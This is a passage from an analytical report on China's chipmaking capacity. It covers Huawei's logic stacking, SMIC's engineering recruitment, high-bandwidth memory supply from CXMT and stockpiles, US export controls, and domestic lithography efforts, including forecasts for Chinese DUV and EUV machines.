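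Better software could also narrow the gap, since processors spend much of their time waiting for data. In one test that Epoch AI cites, changing the software on the same Nvidia rack raised its output nearly fivefold. Chinese AI companies, which cannot easily buy Nvidia's chips, have a strong reason to find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. So far, however, software has widened the gap. The AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend processors, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI called the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips, when they could get them, for at least a few more years.

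### Stacking one layer of logic on another

Since SMIC can't shrink transistors much further, Huawei plans to put them on two dies and bond one on top of the other, a design it calls LogicFolding. The connections between the dies are so fine and dense that engineers can split a single circuit across both, replacing some long wires with short vertical ones. American export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines, and Chinese companies have long experience in packaging.

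Huawei began with phones. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* gives the company's claim of a 53.5 percent gain in transistor density. Phone processors are an easier start than AI processors because they are small and produce little heat. Using an assumed defect density, Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei stacked untested phone dies in pairs, half the pairs would work, compared with only about 1 percent for pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies. Testing the dies first would avoid many of these losses, but the bonding could still fail.

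Huawei expects to use stacking in its Ascend processors from 2030 and to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031. It counts the transistors in all the layers above a given area of the package, so its figures are not comparable with those for an ordinary single-layer process. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that Huawei would reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031 by this method. An AMD processor made by TSMC would already have about 460 million in 2026. Nvidia also plans to stack logic, on a 1.6 nm-class process, in 2028.

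### Engineers from TSMC

SMIC hired TSMC engineers from its earliest years, and in 2005 it agreed to pay TSMC $175 million to settle a lawsuit over trade secrets. Its most important later recruit was Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who had moved to Samsung. TSMC sued him over that move, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. He became co-chief executive of SMIC in October 2017, when the company's most advanced process was 28 nm.

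SMIC began volume production at 14 nm two years later. In December 2020 Liang offered to resign after the board appointed a new vice-chairman without consulting him, but he stayed. In his letter, which became public, he wrote that a development team of more than 2,000 engineers had gone from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, and that the same work would take most companies a decade or more. Liang had an interest in stressing his own part, but the teardowns confirm that 7 nm chips followed within months. He had left TSMC nine years before it launched N7, so he could not have brought that process with him. SMIC could also have learned from later recruits, from chips it took apart, and from Huawei, which had designed processors for N7.

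According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to the group that includes Hua Hong. Until then SMIC was the only Chinese foundry making 7 nm-class logic in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, and it used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Hua Hong's engineers will still have to make these processes work on their own machines.

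### The US-persons rule

In October 2022 the United States tried to restrict this transfer of skills directly. Its new controls barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of certain chips in China without a licence. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, as well as companies and people in the United States. The restricted chips included logic chips at 16/14 nm or below and advanced memory. Support included shipping or servicing equipment, even if the equipment contained nothing American.

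Within days of the rule, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory and other advanced fabs, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some executives and engineers left their jobs, and others changed nationality. AMEC's 2024 annual report lists its founder, Gerald Yin, as Chinese, while earlier reports listed him as American. In 2023 Washington exempted employees of companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so the rule then mainly affected Americans employed by Chinese companies.

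The rule did not stop SMIC. Chips made with its N+2 process appeared in a phone ten months later, and N+3 chips followed two years after that. The rule did not cover Liang or many of the experienced engineers SMIC had hired, because they were Taiwanese. Taiwan has its own restrictions on Chinese recruitment, and in March 2025 its investigators accused SMIC of hiring engineers there through a company registered in Samoa. It is hard to judge how much faster SMIC would have moved with American staff, because Washington tightened its equipment controls on the same day it introduced the rule.

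## CXMT and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory

By the end of 2025 SMIC could make more AI dies than Huawei could use, because Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month. If each wafer supplied 40 Ascend 950 processors, one month's capacity would be enough for 1.8 million, more than Huawei expected to ship in all of 2026. The analysis estimates that Huawei could make more than five million Ascend 910C processors in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but only about 300,000 without foreign HBM. In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to loosen its controls on HBM, but did not ask it to loosen those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

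The Chinese company with the best chance of filling the gap is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) of Hefei, the country's largest maker of DRAM.

### How HBM is made

HBM consists of DRAM dies stacked on top of one another, with thousands of vertical connections through the stack:

1. A memory fab makes the DRAM dies, which are larger than ordinary ones.
2. An etching machine cuts deep, narrow holes in the silicon, and deposition machines line them and fill them with copper. Engineers call these copper columns through-silicon vias (TSVs).
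3. Workers glue the wafer to a rigid carrier so that it does not break, grind it down to about 50 microns, and etch the back until the ends of the columns show.
4. A packaging plant cuts up the wafer, stacks eight or 12 dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps.
5. The packager mounts the stack and the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them.

Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* points out that HBM does not need the latest lithography, so the lack of EUV machines matters less for HBM than for processors. But one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability p^n. At 96 percent per layer, 72 percent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 61 percent of 12-layer ones. In 2026 SK Hynix told investors that shorter stacks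 were a way to get more units from the same capacity.

HBM is fast because it has a wide connection to the processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, a stack of HBM3E, the type in most AI processors sold in 2026, has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second. That gives each stack a maximum of about 1,229 GB a second. A fast memory module in a desktop computer has 64 data lines and delivers about 64 GB a second.

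For each word an AI model writes, the processor has to read many of the model's stored numbers from memory. If it must read W gigabytes per word and its memory delivers B gigabytes a second, it can write at most B / W words a second for any one user, however fast it calculates. Huawei sells the same pair of Ascend 950 dies with two kinds of memory. The 950DT's memory delivers 4,000 GB a second, so with a model that reads 100 GB per word it could write up to 40 words a second. The 950PR's memory delivers 1,600 GB a second, so its limit would be 16. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading the user's question, which takes more calculation for each byte of memory traffic, so slower memory slows it less.

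### The December 2024 control

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. According to the export-control trade journal WorldECR (2024), the requirement applies to memory that delivers more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre. For a stack covering 100 square millimetres, the limit would be 200 GB a second, and even HBM2, which is several generations old, delivers at least 256. The requirement also covers memory made in South Korea, under the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) states that the package of controls is meant to slow China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

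A seller can still ship HBM without a licence for processors below the performance limits, but it must send the memory directly to the packaging plant, not through a distributor. A plant that is not American or allied must return the finished processors to the seller, who counts the memory in them. A discrepancy of more than 1 percent stops further shipments until the seller explains it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also added controls on machines that can etch TSVs at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than seven microns a minute and with less than 2 percent variation.

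Sellers of HBM had until 31 December to comply with the restrictions. The American government and the press had discussed them for months beforehand, so buyers had time to prepare. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the four weeks before the deadline, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million stacks, most of them HBM2E.

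### How long the stockpile lasted

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile and that 20 percent of the memory is lost in packaging. A 910C needs eight of the 16 GB stacks, or ten after allowing for losses, and the older 910B needs half as many. The table gives the results for the stockpile under these assumptions.

| | Stacks, millions |
|---|---|
| Foreign HBM in China at the end of 2024 | 13.0 |
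| Huawei's share | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, late 2024 and 2025 | −1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs in 2025 | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

That would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because memory smuggled in during 2025 left more of the stockpile for 2026. Huawei would then have started 2026 with 4.3 million stacks, enough for about seven months at the 2025 rate of use.

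In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of that year. They listed about 1.3 million Ascend processors across 2024 and 2025. If all of those had used stockpiled memory, with the same losses, they would have taken about 9.8 million stacks and left almost none in the stockpile. Epoch AI counts only the processors made from late 2024 onwards, which is more realistic if Huawei bought the memory for earlier ones separately.

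Later reports are compatible with the stockpile running low in 2026. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, from October 2026, describes Chinese chip companies buying HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. Huawei and three of its Chinese competitors had raised the prices of their AI processors by 20 to 50 percent. The price rises are weaker evidence than the unofficial buying, because memory was scarce worldwide that year and even Nvidia was considering using less of it in a future processor. No one outside Huawei knows how much HBM it has left.

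### Where the memory for 1.5 million processors came from

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to make the same number. The last column of the table converts each group into H100-equivalents.

| Source of memory | Processor | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
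| Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

In eight-bit arithmetic, each Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. The 910C accounts for the rest of Epoch AI's total of 880,000, at about 0.79 of an H100 per chip. The older 910C scores higher partly because it has more silicon and partly because it cannot do eight-bit arithmetic directly, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit arithmetic.

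Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million processors in the year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Processors with Chinese-made HBM supply only about 120,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of Nvidia's total.

Half the units in the estimate depend on Epoch AI's conclusion that the 950PR does not use HBM. Huawei calls the memory its own design and has not named the manufacturer. The memory has low bandwidth and, in a picture of the processor, appears to be too far from the dies to be HBM. However, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* lists 112 GB of HBM on a Huawei card that uses the 950PR. At 16 GB a stack, 750,000 such cards would need more than five million stacks, but Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about two million in 2026. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore more plausible, unless Huawei has a large undiscovered source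 of HBM.

The estimate for smuggling is the least certain. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, and treated anything above their usual level as sales of restricted HBM at $15 per GB. Patel and colleagues had reported that the two companies shipped China non-functional chips with HBM attached, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory, but thought this had stopped in 2025. If smugglers now charge three times the assumed $15, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory.

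### CXMT's growth in HBM

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to convert a growing part of its DRAM capacity to HBM. The table gives its figures for monthly wafer starts, as Epoch AI reports them. Dividing the HBM wafers by their share of capacity gives the implied total.

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | | |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 349,000 |
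| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 420,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 |

Epoch AI assumes a five-month delay from memory wafer to finished processor, so processors completed in 2026 contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's capacity grew steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, it would have started about 86,000 wafers from January to July, and at most 25,000 in the last five months of 2025. The total is at most 111,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 if the year-end rate of 30,000 is multiplied by 12. Epoch AI says these timing adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

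Other estimates of CXMT's capacity vary. The South Korean newspaper MK, as relayed by Wccftech, reported that CXMT planned to devote 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to the older HBM3. That is twice SemiAnalysis's figure for 2026. Citrini Research forecasts that CXMT's total DRAM capacity will be about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. This agrees with the table, while DigiTimes expected 290,000 to 300,000. Forecasts for 2030 vary much more, from 490,000 by Patel and colleagues to 950,000 in a projection reported by the computer hardware website TweakTown.

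At first, the number of working HBM stacks matters more than total capacity. Reuters' sources put the yield of CXMT's HBM3E at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. If these figures describe complete eight-layer stacks, the success rate per layer is about 84 percent at CXMT and 96 percent at SK Hynix. Closing that 12-point gap would nearly triple CXMT's output of working stacks from the same wafers. CXMT has already sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve the yield.

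### The lag behind SK Hynix

SK Hynix earned half of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. SK Hynix and Samsung began commercial production of HBM3E in 2024. By August 2026, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E and several Chinese chip designers were testing it, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. The lag is about two years, but this compares CXMT's trial production with its competitors' commercial production.

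CXMT's lag is longer when measured by performance. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests CXMT's HBM3E came closer to SK Hynix's HBM3. Nvidia used that type of memory in its 2022 H100, which would put CXMT about four years behind. People familiar with the company told The Information that it trailed by three to five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. SK Hynix and Samsung have since moved on to HBM4.

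In October 2025 DigiTimes expected CXMT to make HBM3 in volume in 2026, and HBM3E not until 2027. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that HBM3 had slipped to the second half of 2026, but the first HBM3E came earlier than planned. A packaging plant in Shanghai that DigiTimes expected by the end of 2025 was still under construction a year later. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware found no Chinese company able to make HBM in volume. XMC, a smaller Wuhan company that Epoch AI also counts as a source of domestic supply, had been building an HBM line since early 2024 without any confirmed production.

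### Machines, money and engineers

CXMT equipped its first HBM line with American and Japanese machines. The US government licensed Applied Materials and Lam Research to supply some of them. CXMT expected Washington to put it on the Entity List in 2024, and Patel and colleagues report that it bought several years' worth of tools in advance. Washington had still not listed it in September 2025. CXMT could also buy TSV machines from Japanese suppliers. Older stacking machines are slower than the newest restricted ones, but Patel and colleagues think this adds little to the cost.

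Servicing the equipment may cause more trouble. CXMT's main DRAM process has features of about 16 nm. *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that the 2022 American rules prevent toolmakers from maintaining machines that make such memory in China. Chinese toolmakers are preparing equipment for stacking HBM3, according to Tom's Hardware.

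CXMT is no longer short of money. It listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, on 27 July 2026 and raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) for technology upgrades, research and more production capacity. A sharp rise in the price of ordinary memory took it from a loss in the first nine months of 2025 to a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the same months of 2026. Its third-quarter profit alone nearly matched the amount raised in the listing. The Big Fund's third phase had also invested about $2 billion.

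The high prices also give CXMT a reason to move slowly into HBM. Its main business had a gross margin of about 85 percent in the first half of 2026, so it gives up a safe profit on each wafer it moves from ordinary DRAM to HBM with a 25 percent yield. Its prospectus lists no HBM project, but the Shanghai packaging plant, costing at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), suggests that it intends to make HBM. The government also has strong reasons to press it to make HBM.

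According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT caught up in ordinary DRAM partly by hiring engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and by learning individual process steps from engineers at its foreign toolmakers. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing the company's DRAM technology to CXMT. Such cases may deter other engineers from leaving, but they cannot recover knowledge that has already reached a Chinese fab.

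Even with the recruits, CXMT had the usual trouble with a new product. Its first samples of DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, became unstable at around 60°C, and the company had to change the design and make new masks. In mid-2025 its yield was still only just above 50 percent, and it postponed large-scale production by about half a year. Fewer engineers have experience with HBM, which adds the difficulty of stacking chips to the difficulties of making DRAM. *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026), a report for the South Korean news site iNews24, cites forecasts that CXMT will struggle to make even HBM3 and HBM3E in volume within two to three years.

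### When memory stops being the main limit

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two ratios:

output gap = (usable HBM, Nvidia ÷ Huawei) × (computing power per GB of HBM, Nvidia ÷ Huawei)

| | Usable HBM | Computing power per GB | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 | 2.7 | About 200 |
| 2028 | 11 | 9 | About 100 |

On a logarithmic scale, memory supply accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in 2026 and about half in 2028. Chinese HBM production should grow quickly in those years, while Nvidia plans to pair each gigabyte of memory with far more computing power. Epoch AI concludes that the performance of Huawei's processors will increasingly limit its output from 2028. Even then, doubling its HBM supply would let Huawei make about twice as many processors, provided SMIC and the packaging plants could keep up.

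The forecast would be wrong if, at the end of 2027, CXMT were still well short of 55,000 HBM wafers a month or still discarding three-quarters of its output. Memory would then remain the larger part of the gap in 2028. The forecasts that 박 cites point to this outcome.

The result also depends on the memory capacity of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, a processor whose design is not finished. Epoch AI assumes that it will have 256 GB, though early reports gave 1 TB. With 1 TB and the same speed, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be about 2.3 instead of 9, and memory supply would still explain about three-quarters of the gap.

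A large new supply of foreign HBM would bring the shift forward. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. That would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. If the United States relaxed its control on HBM, Huawei could buy similar quantities legally, and SMIC's capacity might then become the limit.

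## China's effort to make its own chip equipment

SMIC and CXMT built their advanced lines with foreign machines, many of which both companies bought before export controls tightened. Those machines are useful only while engineers can keep them running, and a new advanced line needs more of them. The Chinese government has funded domestic alternatives since at least 2002. By 2026 Chinese toolmakers had won a large share of the market for some production steps, but *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls lithography "the most stubborn bottleneck".

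### Controls on equipment, and the buying before them

The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The Dutch government has barred their sale to China since 2019, and ASML has never sold one to a Chinese customer. TSMC and Samsung were making chips with EUV in 2019, so by 2026 China was seven years behind them in access to the machines. Later controls covered older machines and other production steps.

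| Date | Government | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | No sales of EUV machines |
| October 2022 | United States | Equipment for advanced logic and memory fabs; no unlicensed help from Americans |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of chip equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for ASML's better immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Control extended to an older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, for advanced fabs |
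| December 2024 | United States | 24 more kinds of equipment; about 140 more companies on the Entity List |

Each round of export controls left some equipment that Chinese fabs could still buy. For example, the NXT:1980Di lithography machine can make 7 nm chips with multiple patterning, but Chinese fabs that make only older chips can still import it, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). Buyers also had warning, since the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their 2023 rules in March and applied them in the summer.

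China's share of ASML's sales shows the rush. The figures below come from Hindustan Times, the hardware site TechPowerUp, TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) and Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026).

| Period | China's share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | Equipment sales | Hindustan Times |
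| July–September 2023 | 46% | System sales | TechPowerUp |
| 2024 | 40% | Equipment sales | Hindustan Times |
| 2025 | 29.1% | All net sales | Zhang |
| January–March 2026 | 19% | System sales | TrendForce |
| April–June 2026 | 14% | System sales | TrendForce |
| January–September 2026 | 19% | Revenue | Hindustan Times |

The Dutch rule took effect during the peak quarter of 2023, and ASML could still ship under existing licences until the end of that year. There may have been another rush in 2026. If the three quarters were about equal in size, China's share must have been around 24 percent in the third to raise the average to 19 percent. Congress was then considering a much wider ban, but ASML delivers machines many months after they are ordered, so the timing may be a coincidence.

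Total spending is harder to trace year by year. Chinese chipmakers spent about $1.7 billion on equipment in 2006. In 2021 China imported $40 billion to $50 billion of chip equipment, a range to which volunteers in the RAND Forecasting Initiative had given only a 13 percent chance when asked early that year. Goldman Sachs, cited by TrendForce, expects China to spend $44.3 billion on wafer-fab equipment in 2026 and $60.7 billion in 2028. The 2021 figure covers imports and the Goldman Sachs figures cover all purchases, but neither is evidence that the controls reduced Chinese chipmakers' spending.

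Counts of the lithography machines installed in China differ severalfold. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* reports roughly 1,400 ASML DUV systems there. TechPowerUp attributes the same number to Shen Bo of ASML, but its figure includes measuring machines. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than double the number at the end of 2023, and the AI Futures Project counts about 180 imported between 2021 and 2024. The two smaller figures probably leave out the many older dry machines. If the estimate of 340 is right, Chinese fabs added more than 170 machines in about three years, or at least 57 a year, mostly after the Dutch control took effect.

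### How a fab approves a new machine

Money could not replace these imports quickly, because a fab has to prove each new machine on its own line. For most steps it has one approved model and a recipe tuned to it. A rival machine must match that model so closely that no later step needs to change. Engineers call the process qualification, and it usually runs like this:

1. They install the machine and run blank test wafers, checking for stray particles and uneven films. For lithography they also measure overlay, the accuracy with which each layer lands on the one below.
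2. They split a batch of real wafers. Half go through the old machine at that step and half through the new one, and every other step is the same.
3. They compare the yields and electrical tests of the two halves, adjust the recipe and repeat.
4. They run finished chips hot and at high voltage, typically for 1,000 hours, to find those that would fail early.
5. They send a small part of normal production through the machine for some months and record its output and breakdowns.

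The second and third stages take time because small differences in yield take many wafers to detect. Suppose yields vary from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between the averages of two groups of n wafers then has a standard error of 3 × √(2/n). To detect a difference of one point at two standard errors, the fab needs 72 wafers in each group, and to detect half a point it needs 288 in each.

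Breakdown rates take even longer to measure. If a machine fails every 500 hours on average, engineers must wait about seven months to see ten failures. In a hypothetical but reasonable schedule, a fab might spend one month on installation, six months on three split batches of two months each, six weeks on the stress test and seven months on trial production. The machine would qualify after about 15 months if nothing went wrong. Nikon's first steppers, which had many faults, spent three to four years beside American machines in Japanese fabs.

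A fab that can buy a foreign machine has little reason to try a Chinese one. If a production line sells $100 million of chips a month and a Chinese etcher saves $2 million but reduces output by 1 percent, the lost sales cancel the saving in two months. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had checked domestic lithography machines but no chipmaker had dared to run one. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that SMIC had preferred American equipment until the 2023 restrictions left it no choice.

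### The domestic share and the 50 percent rule

The Made in China 2025 plan set targets that fabs had little reason to help meet. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the plan called for Chinese toolmakers to supply half the equipment for 90–32 nm processes before 2020 and 30 percent of the equipment for 20–14 nm processes before 2025. They were also to make immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The immersion target slipped by at least a year and a half.

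The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chip equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Progress varied widely between chipmaking steps.

| Step | Position of Chinese suppliers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and resist removal | About 50% self-sufficient in 2025 | Reuters |
| Etching | Naura in use at 14 nm and on test at 7 nm; AMEC also supplies fabs | Reuters |
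| Photoresist for finer DUV light | Below 1% | AI Futures Project |
| Immersion DUV lithography | First machines in 2026 | TrendForce |
| EUV lithography | One prototype, no working chips | Reuters |

The figures for cleaning and etching come from Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), which disclosed an unpublished government rule. Chipmakers that want state approval to build or expand a plant must show through their purchase tenders that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make exceptions when supply is tight and relax the requirement for advanced production lines. One source told Reuters that officials want the share to be much higher than half and eventually 100 percent.

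Lithography makes the rule stricter than its 50 percent threshold suggests. ASML had about a fifth of world equipment sales in 2025. If a new fab spends 20 percent of its budget on foreign lithography and officials count by value, it must buy 62.5 percent (50 / 80) of its other equipment from Chinese suppliers. Local suppliers had a quarter of the whole market in 2026, or about 31 percent of the market outside lithography by the same arithmetic. The rule therefore requires new plants to buy about twice the national average share from domestic suppliers.

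Chinese toolmakers would also have to expand fast, because a quarter of the spending Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2026 is about $11 billion, and half of its forecast for 2028 is about $30 billion.

The rule also applies where foreign machines are still available, so the fabs in effect subsidize Chinese toolmakers. The fabs accept some extra cost and lower yield, and the toolmakers get wafers to learn from. One of Reuters' sources credited the rule with speeding up Naura's progress in etching. In the first half of 2025, Naura's revenue rose 30 percent to 16 billion yuan, and AMEC's rose 44 percent to 5 billion. Because Lam Research can no longer service its etchers at these fabs, Naura also makes replacements for their worn chucks, the parts that hold the wafer. TrendForce reports that the memory maker YMTC, which once bought half its equipment from American suppliers, is now moving to fabs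 built mainly with Chinese machines.

State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, but the orders were worth only 850 million yuan in total. The average order was about 2 million yuan ($290,000), while an ASML immersion machine costs nearly $90 million. Most of the orders must have been for parts or very simple machines.

### From SMEE to Aishengna

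Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on DUV machines since its founding in 2002. A state research programme assigned it to build a dry DUV machine using 193 nm light. That effort fell well short, and a second programme started again in 2008. SMEE sold about $50 million of a simpler model in the early 2010s, then dropped it for lack of interest. Its 90 nm machine, the SSA600, reached the prototype stage in 2011, and almost none have sold since. In December 2023 a shareholder announced a 28 nm machine online and soon deleted the post. SMEE sold most of its machines to packaging plants, and in 2025 it moved that business into a new company, AMIES.

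SMEE gave a more positive account in November 2026, when it told state media that several of its dry machines had run for long periods at leading Chinese chipmakers and supported the output of more than 10 million wafers, according to Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. Each wafer passes through lithography dozens of times. One machine running full time at an assumed 150 wafers an hour would handle about 1.2 million passes a year, so ten million passes would take about eight machines one year. The claim is consistent with a small but real foothold in the older processes that dry machines are suited to.

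The immersion machines come from a newer company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a July 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan. It took in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked startup whose 28 nm prototype SMIC began testing in 2025. Aishengna plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

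Merging the teams addresses a complaint industry leaders had made publicly. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's co-founder and the heads of several Chinese chip companies called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and wanted a national effort to build a Chinese ASML.

Reports disagree about how far along the first machines are. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that all five had been delivered and were being tested in fabs by 30 July. But two people cited by The Information that week expected deliveries at some point in 2026, and a Reuters source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Some components reportedly still come from Japan. JP Morgan's analysts warned that a handful of machines does not prove high-volume capability, which depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands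 of wafers.

Twenty-five machines would be few compared with 340, but they could add significant capacity if they worked well. An immersion machine that exposed 140 wafers an hour and ran 80 percent of the time would make about 81,000 exposures a month. If a 7 nm process needs 40 immersion exposures per wafer, 25 such machines could support about 50,000 wafers a month, slightly more than SMIC's estimated capacity at 7 nm and below in 2025. Aishengna's machines are unproven and built for 28 nm, so they are more likely to take over easier layers and free ASML's machines for the difficult ones.

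### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved.

The engineers came largely from ASML. A recruitment drive begun in 2019 offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. The team includes recently retired Chinese-born ASML staff, who work under false names. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components in front of cameras and receive a bonus if they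 succeed. The parts come from old ASML machines, second-hand markets and restricted Nikon and Canon equipment, sometimes through intermediaries who hide the buyer's identity.

The prototype trails ASML's machines mainly in its optics. The source fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and mirrors carry the resulting light to the wafer. The best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent (0.7^11) is left after 11 reflections. If the mirrors reflected 65 percent, only 0.9 percent would be left, and the machine would need a source more than twice as strong to expose wafers at the same speed. Zeiss takes months to make each mirror and sells EUV optics only to ASML.

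The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Producing working chips is much easier than volume production. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* recounts that the company shipped sample machines to customers in 2006. Chipmakers did not use EUV in volume until 2019.

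### Forecasts from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the progress of AI, turned that history into dates for China. It defined two milestones: large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines at 7 nm, and of Chinese EUV machines at 5 nm. Its method takes a point A on the Western path, finds the year China reached something similar, and adds the time the West needed to get from A to the milestone B:

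forecast = China's date for A + (Western date for B − Western date for A)

| Machine | Point A in the West | China's equivalent | Years from A to B | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, 7 nm | First DUV research machine, 1988 | SMEE founded, 2002 | 30 | 2032 |
| DUV, 7 nm | ASML's first DUV machine, 1991 | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 27 | 2038 |
| DUV, 7 nm | ASML's machines of 2007 | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 8 | 2033 |
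| DUV, 7 nm | ASML's machines of 2007 | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 11 | 2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | EUV consortium, 1997 | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 23 | 2038 |
| EUV, 5 nm | EUV consortium, 1997 | Serious effort begins, 2021 | 23 | 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | ASML's demonstration machines, 2008 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 12 | 2037 |
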